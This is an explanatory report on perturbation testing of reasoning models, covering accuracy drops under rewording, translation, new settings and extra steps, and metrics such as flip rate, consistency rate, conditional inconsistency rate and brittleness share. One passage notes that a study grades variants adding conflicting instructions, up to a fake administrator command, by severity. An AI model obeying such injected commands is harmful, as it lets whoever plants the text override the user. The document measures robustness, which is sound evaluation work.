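# Perturbation testing of reasoning models: how accuracy holds up when wording, language, cultural setting and complexity change

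## What perturbation testing is and what it is meant to show

Perturbation testing checks how much a language model's correct answers depend on the exact form of the question. A researcher makes a controlled change (the perturbation) to a published question with a known answer (the original), then gives the model both the original and the changed question (the variant). The accuracy drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. Stability is the broader term for how little a model's correctness changes between variants or between runs.

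The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that developers use to compare models. Much of the recent work concerns reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps (the reasoning trace) before the final answer. Developers report these models' progress mainly as benchmark accuracy. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object that this measure reduces reasoning to the share of final answers that match the answer key.

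A benchmark gives full marks for a correct answer whether the model reached it by memorization, comprehension or reasoning, three processes that Nwadike and colleagues distinguish. In their terms, memorization is near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen, and it fails once the wording changes more than a little. Comprehension, which they define somewhat unusually, is learned association. It survives paraphrase but requires no working-out. For example, if Sammy wants to go where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" from a list because it has learned to associate that phrase with "people". Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which the model uses the results so far to choose each next step and decide when to stop.

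Models can also get answers right through cruder shortcuts. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, deleted the question from elementary word problems and left only the story. The best solver they tried still got 77.7% of the problems in one standard collection right.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes an accuracy score even harder to interpret because the model may remember the answers. Nwadike and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which the training data contain many problems of the same type as the test. A model that has seen three such problems may have to work out the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next with something closer to muscle memory. Accuracy can be identical in all these cases, so it cannot show on its own whether the model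 can solve that type of problem or remembers the question.

### One problem in several versions

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that recurs throughout this literature. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) reproduces one of its training problems, about a girl called Natalia who sells clips to her friends. The table condenses this problem and lists five perturbations of it.

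| Version | Text | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (condensed) | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips does she sell in total? | 72 |
| Paraphrase | In April 48 friends each bought a clip from Natalia. Her May sales came to half of that. What was her total for the two months? | 72 |
| New name and numbers | Omar sells clips to 76 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips does he sell in total? | 114 |
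| Translation | Natalia verkauft im April Haarspangen an 48 Freunde und im Mai halb so viele. Wie viele Haarspangen verkauft sie insgesamt? | 72 |
| New setting | Wanjiru sells kangas (printed cotton cloths) to 48 neighbours in Mombasa in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in total? | 72 |
| Extra step | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April, half as many clips in May, and twice as many in June as in May. How many clips does she sell in total? | 120 |

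The paraphrase, the translation and the new setting are answer-preserving perturbations, because they keep the meaning that matters for the solution and therefore the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical criterion, under which a change qualifies if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information that the solver needs. New numbers change the answer but keep the method. The extra step changes both the answer and the difficulty.

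Even a change that preserves the answer can make a problem slightly easier or harder. In the published problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends, and the answer is correct only if each friend buys one. The paraphrase above states this explicitly, which arguably makes the question easier.

The meaning of a fall in accuracy depends on which of these changes caused it. A fall on paraphrased problems suggests that the model depends on the wording, since little else has changed. A fall on problems with new numbers suggests that the model had memorized the published answers, provided the new calculations are no harder than the old ones. Translation also tests the model's command of the other language, and a new cultural setting may involve goods, currencies or customs that the model knows less well, so a model could fail either version even if its arithmetic is sound.

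Some drop in accuracy is expected when a problem gains an extra step. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will solve about 90% of two-step problems and 86% of three-step ones without any change in method. The useful measure is how much more steeply accuracy falls than this.

Some small edits should change the answer, and these catch the opposite fault, which is giving the same answer when it should change. In an example from Patel and colleagues, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. Jack ends up with 5 pens and Mary with 8, so swapping the name in the question changes the answer. A model that ignored the question and used only the story would look stable under paraphrase but fail here. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) also includes variants that have no answer, where the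 correct response is to say so.

### The argument from equivalent questions

Answer-preserving perturbations carry most of the theoretical weight, because they support a short argument:

1. A solver who works only from the content of a problem gives the same answer to equivalent versions of it.
2. On certain questions, the model gives different answers to equivalent versions.
3. So on those questions the model does not work from content alone.

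The conclusion applies only to the questions on which the answers differed, and it does not rule out that the model uses content and wording together.

Most authors in the field take the first premise more or less for granted. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, treat resistance to surface changes as a critical attribute of robust reasoning, and Golsefid applies the same idea to paraphrase. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives it a mathematical form. Write $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text $x$, and $t(x)$ for the same text after a change that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such change,

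$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

A model that is wrong in the same way every time satisfies this condition. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore build correctness in. If $C_k$ is 1 when the model answers version $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, they require

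$$C_0 = C_1 = \dots = C_K = 1$$

for every problem of the type under study, at every size. That is a severe standard, and deliberately so: they regard it as a necessary condition for saying that a model has a given competence at all.

Testing the second premise requires matched pairs of questions, because average accuracy can hide cases where a model gets one version right and the other wrong. Jiang and Zhai gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether one person stood in front of another. The variants reversed the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the names and statements. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the variants, but it got exactly one of the two versions right on 32.9% of the pairs.

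### Objections

People make mistakes too, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot reason. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* (Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 25 adults to 320 one-step word problems in German. The participants were right about 93% of the time, but they did worse when the calculation involved carrying or borrowing, and when a cue word suggested the wrong operation, for example when a man has "spent" money but the solution is to add.

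The change closest to a pure paraphrase replaced a verb with a noun, so that "he earns 15 euros" became a sentence about "the earning of 15 euros". This slowed people by about 0.28 seconds and had no detectable effect on accuracy, although a small effect would be hard to see because scores were so near the maximum. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared people and models directly, on text classification rather than mathematics. Both shifted their judgements when the set of labels or its format changed, but typing errors and a reversed label order affected people less than models.

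The first premise describes an ideal solver, and real solvers meet it to varying degrees. This weakens any argument based on only a few changed answers. It is a weaker defense of a model that often changes its answer after rewordings that people handle easily.

Answers can also differ by chance, because language models usually pick their words by sampling. This run-to-run variation means the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model solves a problem on 80% of attempts whatever the wording. It will then solve only one of the two versions in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of original-variant pairs, even though the wording has no effect. Højer's condition avoids this problem because it compares probabilities, but an experimenter who asks each question once sees only single answers. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat the spread they found between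 variants as an upper bound on the effect of the wording. Getting more than a bound requires rerunning the unchanged question as well.

A model may also reason soundly and still answer wrongly because something else failed. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for treating every failure on a test as proof that the ability is missing. The most obvious other source of failure is arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, found calculation errors so common in the models of the day that they trained the models to call a calculator. Another source is how models read text, which they receive in chunks called tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry" arriving as "str", "aw" and "berry". When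 a model makes mistakes about the letters in such a word, the problem is more like one of perception than of reasoning, and typing errors in a question may well cause similar trouble.

The three-line argument still holds despite this objection, because a model thrown off by its tokens is not working from content alone. But it doesn't follow that the model cannot reason. Jiang and Zhai accept this limit, since paired answers show that the model was no longer correct after the change but don't show why. Finding the cause takes further controls, such as giving the model a calculator or choosing new numbers that keep the arithmetic equally easy.

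Stable answers do not show that a model reasons correctly, because it can be consistently wrong or favour one answer. In Jiang and Zhai's ordering task with eight names, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs. Averaged over all list lengths, though, its agreement was no higher than would be expected from independent answers with the same lean towards yes or no.

A model may also have trained on the rewordings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

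They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the untouched half. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not change, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 started near guessing level on it. A model trained this way could pass a paraphrase test and still fail on a related type of problem. Passing therefore supports a claim of competence only over the range tested, though failure on equivalent questions can still count against the claim.

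### History: from CheckList to GSM8K

Perturbation testing predates reasoning models. In 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, introduced CheckList, a procedure for testing language-processing systems such as sentiment classifiers. It borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers who do not know the correct output can still check whether it changes as it should when the input changes. CheckList has invariance tests, where the prediction should not change, and directional tests, where it should change in a known way. It also includes very simple cases that any competent system should handle. One invariance test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet counts as a complaint. The swaps changed the prediction in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases across three commercial systems and two research models.

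Patel and colleagues applied the approach to mathematics in March 2021. They varied 100 elementary problems as in the example of Jack and Mary's pens. The best solvers of the time had done well on the existing collections, but they solved fewer than half of the resulting problems.

GSM8K followed in October of that year. Cobbe and colleagues had people write 8,500 problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, and estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them. The largest models were still poor at them. A naive extrapolation from the GPT-3 family suggested that scoring 80% would take around 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the biggest model tested had. In Golsefid's 2026 experiments, the small reasoning model o4-mini scored 98% on 100 of the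 original test problems, so these are of little use for comparing strong models.

Cobbe and colleagues also avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, so that a model's success on one would be little evidence that it had seen another. Later researchers deliberately created such variants. In 2024, the GSM-Symbolic benchmark turned 100 of the original problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers.

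## How stability is calculated

All measures of stability start from the same grid of results. Each row is a question, each column is a variant, and each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For $N$ questions and $k$ variants, $Y_{ij}$ is the score on variant $j$ of question $i$, and $Y_{i0}$ is the score on the original question.

A researcher can average each column to get the model's score on each variant, then compare the scores. Or they can check each row to see how often the model switches between right and wrong on the same question. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model's stability.

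### Comparing average scores

When there are several variants, the accuracy drop uses their average score:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_0 - \bar{A}, \qquad A_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_{i0}, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_{ij}.$$

The accuracy drop measures how much lower the published score would have been if the benchmark had used the variants instead. Definitions differ slightly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the original question in the average, so with five paraphrases a 6-point drop becomes 5 points. Some researchers also report the drop as a fraction of the original score. Falls from 80% to 72% and from 40% to 32% are both 8 points, but the first is a 10% loss and the second a 20% loss.

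The bigger problem, which Jiang and Zhai's matched pairs exposed, is that changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 original questions correctly. On the reworded versions, it gets 14 of those 70 wrong and 12 of the other 30 right, for a score of 68. Accuracy drops by 2 points, yet correctness changed on 26 questions. Faghih and colleagues therefore report a flip rate for each direction, which here would be 14/70 = 20% from right to wrong and 12/30 = 40% from wrong to right. When there are several paraphrases, they first take the model's most common answer across all versions, so a question doesn't count as a flip if the model gets the original and three of six paraphrases right.

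Worst-variant accuracy is the lowest of the column scores, $\min_j A_j$, where $A_j$ is the accuracy on variant $j$. It shows how low the score falls across the changes tested. For each type of perturbation, Romanou and colleagues subtract the lowest score in the group from the score on the originals. They also report the range, which is the best score minus the worst.

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below a model's true accuracy, even when the variants have no effect on the model. If a model solves every question with probability 90%, whatever the wording, its score on each variant of a 100-question test has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of six such scores will be around 86% on average, and the lowest of twenty around 84%. Adding variants therefore tends to lower the worst-case score, so comparisons between studies are only fair if they used similar numbers of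 variants.

The standard deviation of the column scores measures how much accuracy typically varies between variants, and it depends less on a single extreme score. But it is calculated from column averages, so it can miss changes on individual questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong on exactly one of six variants each, with ten errors per variant. Every column score is then 90%, so the standard deviation is zero and worst-variant accuracy is 90%. If the model also scored 90% on the original questions, there is no accuracy drop either. The model looks perfectly stable on all three measures, even though its correctness changes with the wording on 60 of the questions.

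### Following each question across its variants

The remaining measures avoid this by starting with the rows. Let $p_i$ be the share of question $i$'s variants that the model answers correctly. The spread within the row is

$$g_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

which Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, call the invariance gap. It is the standard deviation of a row of ones and zeros. A question the model gets right in five of six variants has a gap of 0.37, and one it gets right in three of six has the maximum, 0.5. Averaged over questions, the gap answers the question of how much correctness typically varies when only the version changes.

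A model that is always wrong also has a gap of zero, a pattern that *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes in weaker models. The gap differs from a count of changed answers, because a model that switches from one wrong answer to another still has only zeros in its row.

XParaCon, a measure from Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, also uses the standard deviation within each question, but with finer data. Choi tests multiple-choice questions in three wordings, and shuffles the answer options eight times for each wording. Each wording therefore gets an accuracy between 0 and 1 rather than a single right or wrong. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the three accuracies for question $i$, then

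$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\right).$$

The minus sign makes higher scores better, and the logarithm means that each extra point means the spread has halved. An average standard deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and 0.125 gives 3. A gain from 4 to 5 is therefore a much smaller change in behavior than a gain from 1 to 2. A model with no spread gets an infinite score, even if it is wrong every time. If shuffling leaves a model with a 50% chance of picking the right option under any wording, each accuracy over eight shuffles has a standard error of about 0.18, so the three accuracies will usually differ by chance even though the wording has no effect. Dividing by two instead of three when calculating the standard deviation also lowers every finite score by about 0.29.

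The consistency rate gives credit for a question only if the model gets every variant right:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_{j=1}^{k} Y_{ij}.$$

This measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version, so a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong. A cautious user can read it as the share of questions on which the model is reliable however they are phrased. Thomas and Thomas call it the semantic consistency rate (SCR), and Faghih and colleagues call it reliable capability. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics problems with several randomized versions of each, calls it effective accuracy.

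In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) call the same calculation "worst accuracy" when the variants are reorderings of the answer options. That term is easy to confuse with worst-variant accuracy. In the example with 60 unstable questions, worst-variant accuracy is 90% but "worst accuracy" is 40%, because the model answers only 40 questions correctly in all six variants.

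The argument for the consistency rate is that two different kinds of model can have the same average. Goliakova and colleagues point out that an average of 0.5 can come from a model that always solves the same half of the questions, or from one that has an even chance on every question.

The best-case counterpart is the share of questions with at least one correct variant. Faghih and colleagues treat this as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, and call the difference between it and the consistency rate the reliability gap. That interpretation is reasonable for open questions but not for multiple choice, because someone guessing among four options will get at least one of six variants right 82% of the time.

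### Same accuracy, different consistency

Take 100 questions with 6 variants each, and a model that gets 540 of the 600 answers right. Its average accuracy is 90%. The consistency rate depends on where the 60 wrong answers fall:

| | All errors in 10 questions | One error in each of 60 questions | Errors independent, same chance everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
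| Consistency rate | 90% | 40% | about 53% |
| Right in at least one variant | 90% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Mean invariance gap | 0 | 0.22 | about 0.19 |

In the first column, the model answers ten questions wrong in every form and the other ninety right in every form. In the second, it answers 60 questions wrong in one form each and makes no other errors. The third column assumes that each answer has a 90% chance of being right, regardless of the question or the wording. The chance of six right answers in a row is then $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

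The first two cases are also the extremes. With average accuracy $\bar{A}$ and $k$ variants, the consistency rate must satisfy

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - k(1-\bar{A})\big) \ \leq\ S\ \leq\ \bar{A}.$$

The upper limit applies when errors pile up in as few questions as possible, and the lower when each error spoils a different question.

Average accuracy doesn't determine the mean invariance gap either. Thomas and Thomas describe a correlation between the mean gap and accuracy as algebraically inevitable, because the gap is a function of $p_i$. That is true for a single question but too strong for an average over many, as the bottom row of the table shows. Average accuracy only limits the mean gap, which can't exceed $\sqrt{\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})}$. This limit is 0.30 here and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so very accurate models will have small gaps, whatever the reason for their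 few errors.

### Why consistency partly restates accuracy

In the independent case, the model makes random errors 10% of the time and is not sensitive to wording. Requiring six correct answers still produces a 47% failure rate. The same thing happens with G-Pass@k, which requires a set share of correct answers over repeated runs of one unchanged question.

This compounding magnifies differences in accuracy. A second model that slips independently 5% of the time would have a consistency rate of $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$. The two models differ by 5 points in accuracy and by about 20 points in consistency, though wording affects neither. Thomas and Thomas found that most of the difference in consistency rate between the models they tested came from this compounding. *UGMathBench* magnifies the difference further with a ratio called robustness efficiency, which divides the gap between average accuracy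 and the consistency rate by the consistency rate. The ratio is 0.69 for the first model and 0.29 for the second, and it grows without limit as the consistency rate nears zero.

Adding variants has a similar effect. At 90% accuracy with independent errors, the consistency rate is 73% with three variants, 53% with six and 35% with ten. A consistency rate therefore means little without the number of variants used.

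To separate compounding from other effects, Thomas and Thomas randomly reassign each model's correct and wrong answers across all questions and variants, recompute the consistency rate, and repeat this 10,000 times. The shuffled rates show what to expect from that level of accuracy if errors had no connection to particular questions. In the example, they would center on about 53%, so an actual rate of 90% would mean that errors cluster in certain questions. The rate could also fall below 53%, to 40%, if errors were spread more evenly than chance would produce, so the independent result is not a floor in general, although Thomas and Thomas call it one.

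Failures can cluster on certain questions simply because those questions are harder, even if wording has no effect. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and solves each of the others with probability 80%, whatever the wording. Average accuracy is again 90%, but the expected consistency rate is the average of $1$ and $0.8^6 = 0.26$, or 63%, which is 10 points above the independent benchmark. The shuffle therefore shows that failures depend on the question, but not how much of the remaining variation comes from wording and how much from chance.

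### Counting only the questions a model knows

The conditional inconsistency rate, or CIR, which Thomas and Thomas propose as a remedy, leaves out questions that the model can't answer in their original form:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{questions right in the original but wrong in at least one variant}}{\text{questions right in the original}}.$$

It answers the question: if the model got the published version right, how likely is it that some equivalent version will catch it out?

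CIR corrects for questions that are too hard for a model. For example, one model might always solve the same 90 of 100 questions and never the other 10, while another always solves the same 60 and never the other 40. Both have a CIR of zero because neither model's result on any question ever changes. Their consistency rates, however, are 90% and 60%, which makes the second model look less stable.

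To compare models more fairly, Thomas and Thomas also compute CIR on the questions that every model answers correctly in the original form. Otherwise each model would be scored on a different set of questions, and a strong model's set would include harder ones. However, the shared set leans towards easy questions, and adding one weak model can shrink it.

Neither version removes the compounding. Suppose the model with 90% accuracy also gets 90 of the 100 originals right. If it misses the same ten questions every time, its CIR is zero. If its errors are independent, getting the original right doesn't make it more likely to get the variants right, and its CIR is $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$. For the model with independent slips at 5%, CIR is 26%. The two models are equally insensitive to wording, yet the less accurate one looks nearly twice as inconsistent. Both figures would rise with more variants.

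Thomas and Thomas argue that the compounding objection cannot arise once every question in the calculation is one the model got right. This seems mistaken, though they do accept that CIR still falls as accuracy rises. The connection is easiest to see if $S^{+}$ stands for the share of questions that the model answers correctly in the original and in every variant. Then

$$\text{CIR} = 1 - \frac{S^{+}}{A_0},$$

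so CIR is the consistency rate rescaled by original accuracy. The rescaling takes out the questions missed in the original, but the all-or-nothing requirement remains.

One correct answer doesn't show that a model can reliably solve a question. If a model solves a question half the time under any wording, the question has a 50% chance of counting as known. If it does count, the model has a 98% chance of failing at least one of six variants. Thomas and Thomas therefore sample eight answers to each version and count a flip as systematic only if the model gets the variant right in at most a quarter of the samples. This is an improvement because it separates wordings that the model reliably gets wrong from those it got wrong by chance.

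CIR excludes questions that the model misses in their original form but solves in a variant. These questions may be among the more interesting ones if the published wording is unusually confusing.

The robustness score in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) is a related but less strict measure. It starts from the same originally correct questions but averages the share of variants that remain correct, instead of failing a question for one error. In the independent case, the score is 90% with either three variants or thirty. Because it doesn't compound as variants are added, it is easier to compare across studies. It still tracks accuracy, as the 90% shows, and Şenol and colleagues caution against treating the correlation between the two as a discovery.

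### Splitting the variance

A different approach is to ask what share of all the variation in the grid comes from differences between versions of the same question. The total variance of a set of ones and zeros with average $\bar{A}$ is $\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})$, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{A})^2}_{\text{between questions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within questions}}.$$

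The first part is large when some questions are consistently easier for the model than others. The second part is the average of the squared invariance gaps, and it is large when correctness changes between variants of the same question. Romanou and colleagues divide the second part by the total and call the result a brittleness score. This report calls it the brittleness share.

For example, a model might be given two questions with four variants each. It answers all four variants of the first question correctly and two variants of the second.

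1. Six of eight answers are right, so $\bar{A} = 0.75$ and the total variance is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$.
2. The two questions have accuracies of 1 and 0.5. Each is 0.25 away from the average, so the variance between questions is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.
3. The first question has no variance within it and the second has $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The average is 0.125.
4. The parts add up to 0.1875, and the brittleness share is $0.125 / 0.1875$, or two thirds.

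The calculation follows the same logic as the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this law to distinguish the noise caused by sampling a model's answers from the noise caused by having a limited set of questions. With a related aim, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides the variation in outcomes across repeated runs of an AI agent by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, so that a less capable agent doesn't automatically look less reliable.

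Dividing by the total can give a high brittleness share to a model that is hardly brittle. Suppose a model gets 599 of 600 answers right and misses one variant of one question. Its total variance is tiny, but most of it lies within that question, so its brittleness share is 83%. The share describes only the make-up of the variation, so readers also need the total variance or the accuracy to tell a large problem from a negligible one.

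The three cases with 90% accuracy have brittleness shares of 0%, 93% and about 83%. The last figure again comes from chance alone. When all questions are equally hard and errors are independent, the expected share is about $(k-1)/k$, so it approaches 100% as the number of variants, $k$, increases.

Repeated runs, which Romanou and colleagues did not have, would split the variance three ways. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gets variant $j$ of question $i$ right, and $\bar{q}_i$ its average over the variants of that question. Then

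$$\text{total} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{q}_i)}_{\text{questions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{wording}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{ij}\big[q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{reruns}}.$$

The second question in the small example has two right answers out of four, and the grid can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may always solve two of the variants and never the other two, in which case the whole 0.125 comes from differences in wording. Or it may have a 50% chance of solving each variant, in which case the whole 0.125 comes from differences between reruns.

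To combine benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances across benchmarks, then divide the within-question sum by the total. If one benchmark has a within-question variance of 0.01 out of a total of 0.02, and another has 0.02 out of 0.20, their shares are 50% and 10%. The plain average of these shares is 30%, but the pooled share is 0.03/0.22, or about 14%. Pooling keeps nearly saturated benchmarks from dominating the result. It also gives the most weight to benchmarks where the model scores near 50%, because total variance peaks there.

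### Changes of different sizes

So far every variant has counted equally. Golsefid, whose tests come in five levels of severity, instead weights each answer by how much the text changed:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{2M_i}{T_i}.$$

The index $i$ runs over tests rather than questions, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $M_i$ is the number of matching characters between the original and the variant, and $T_i$ is the combined length of the two texts. Identical texts get a weight of 0.

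Despite its name, this is accuracy with heavier weight on more altered text. Suppose a model passes a test with weight 0.1 and fails one with weight 0.5. Its accuracy is 50% and its magnitude-weighted stability is $0.1/0.6$, or 17%. If it fails the first and passes the second, the figure is 83%. The comparison with plain accuracy is informative, because a lower weighted figure means that errors concentrate where the text changed most. On its own the number says little about stability in the usual sense. A model that solves the same 60% of questions in every version scores 0.60, although its correctness never changes. (For questions with no valid answer, $c_i$ can also take values in between, depending on how clearly the model recognizes the problem.)

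The weights are also flawed, because character overlap is a poor guide to how hard a change is. In a 90-character problem made up of two equally long sentences, swapping the sentences leaves every word intact but gives a weight of 0.5, because the matching procedure keeps characters in order and can line up only one of the two sentences. Adding 90 characters of irrelevant text at the end gives 0.33. Misspelling five characters gives about 0.06, even if the errors fall in the words that specify the operation.

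Golsefid partly accounts for this problem. It assigns severity levels to variants that add conflicting instructions based on how explicit the conflict is, from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. But the weight in the stability formula is still based on characters, so a short, forceful command can have the highest severity level and count for less than a long, polite suggestion.

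The collapse point makes use of the levels directly. If $A(L_k)$ is accuracy at severity level $k$ and $A(L_0)$ is accuracy on the unperturbed questions, it is

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : A(L_k) < 0.8 \times A(L_0)\}.$$

The collapse point is the first level at which a model loses more than a fifth of its starting accuracy. It measures how much of a given change the model can tolerate. The threshold is relative, so that weaker models can be judged against their own starting accuracy. A model that starts at 90% collapses when it falls below 72%, and one that starts at 50% collapses when it falls below 40%. If accuracy never falls that far, the collapse point is undefined.

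The 80% threshold is a convention, and small differences around it can decide the result. For two models that both start at 90%, the threshold is 72%. If the first scores 88%, 84%, 80%, 76% and 72% over the five levels, it has no collapse point, because it never falls below 72%. If the second scores 88%, 86%, 71%, 85% and 84%, its collapse point is level 3, even though it recovers at level 4 and scores higher than the first model at the two highest levels. Level 3 also means different things for typing errors and paraphrases, because each type of change has its own severity bands.

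With few questions per level, a model can appear to collapse by chance. Suppose a model starts at 90% and has a true accuracy of 85% at all five levels, with 20 independent questions at each. At any one level, it has about a 7% chance of getting 14 or fewer right, which puts it below the threshold. Over five levels, about 29% of such models would fall below the threshold at least once and appear to collapse, even though their true accuracy is only 5 points below where it started.

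## Asking the same question again

Before attributing a changed answer to a perturbation, a researcher needs to rerun the original question as a control, to measure how often the answer changes anyway. If 12% of answers change between two runs of the original and 13% change between the original and a paraphrase, the paraphrase has had little effect.

A simpler design takes one answer to each version. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), for example, replaces names or reformats numbers in GSM8K problems, and counts a flip when the model gets the original right and the variant wrong. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues show how a control can change the conclusion. They edited 100 medical cases in four ways, then had two Llama models answer three yes-or-no questions about each version, ten times per question. To see how much two sets of ten answers differ by chance, they pooled the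 answers to the original and the edited case and reshuffled them 10,000 times.

The edits changed the answers by more than chance in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Rewriting the case in an uncertain or colorful style did so in every combination. Swapping the patient's gender did so in two of six combinations, and removing any mention of gender did so in none. On one question, the two models' answers shifted by almost the same amount, but the shift exceeded chance variation only for the larger model, whose answers varied less on reruns.

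### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $y_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and over 99.99% at $T=0.1$. At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, the output should then be the same every time.

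In practice, a model's calculations may give slightly different results when the same question is asked again, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays this explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their question is in.

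These tiny differences change the output only when the top two tokens are almost tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). But a long reasoning trace has many points where a near tie can occur, and one different token can change the rest of the trace.

A model can give the same answer on every rerun and still be right or wrong partly by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that at temperature 0.8, most of the variation on a code-reasoning benchmark came from rerunning the same questions. At 0.2, most of it came from differences between questions, but the total variation was about the same. Lowering the temperature seems to have turned questions that the models sometimes solved into ones they nearly always or nearly never solved.

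### ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much results vary when nothing in the set-up changes. It makes two comparisons, generally with 30 runs per configuration, although some combinations of model and task had only 10 or 20. The first compares 10 strategies for using the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, such as asking it directly, taking a vote over several answers, or searching through a tree of partial solutions. The second compares 12 models, all prompted directly. Both use six tasks: an arithmetic puzzle, programming, questions that require several documents, college science, expert-level exam questions and sonnet writing.

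On the multi-document task, the top strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the top model beat its rival in 88%. Leaving ties aside, two identical systems would each win half the time. Comparing one run of each strategy would give the wrong winner nearly a quarter of the time. If scores are roughly normal and equally spread, the two strategies' averages differ by about one standard deviation of a single run's score, and averaging nine runs of each would reduce the error rate to about 1%. Both win rates come from a single task and depend on how close the rivals were.

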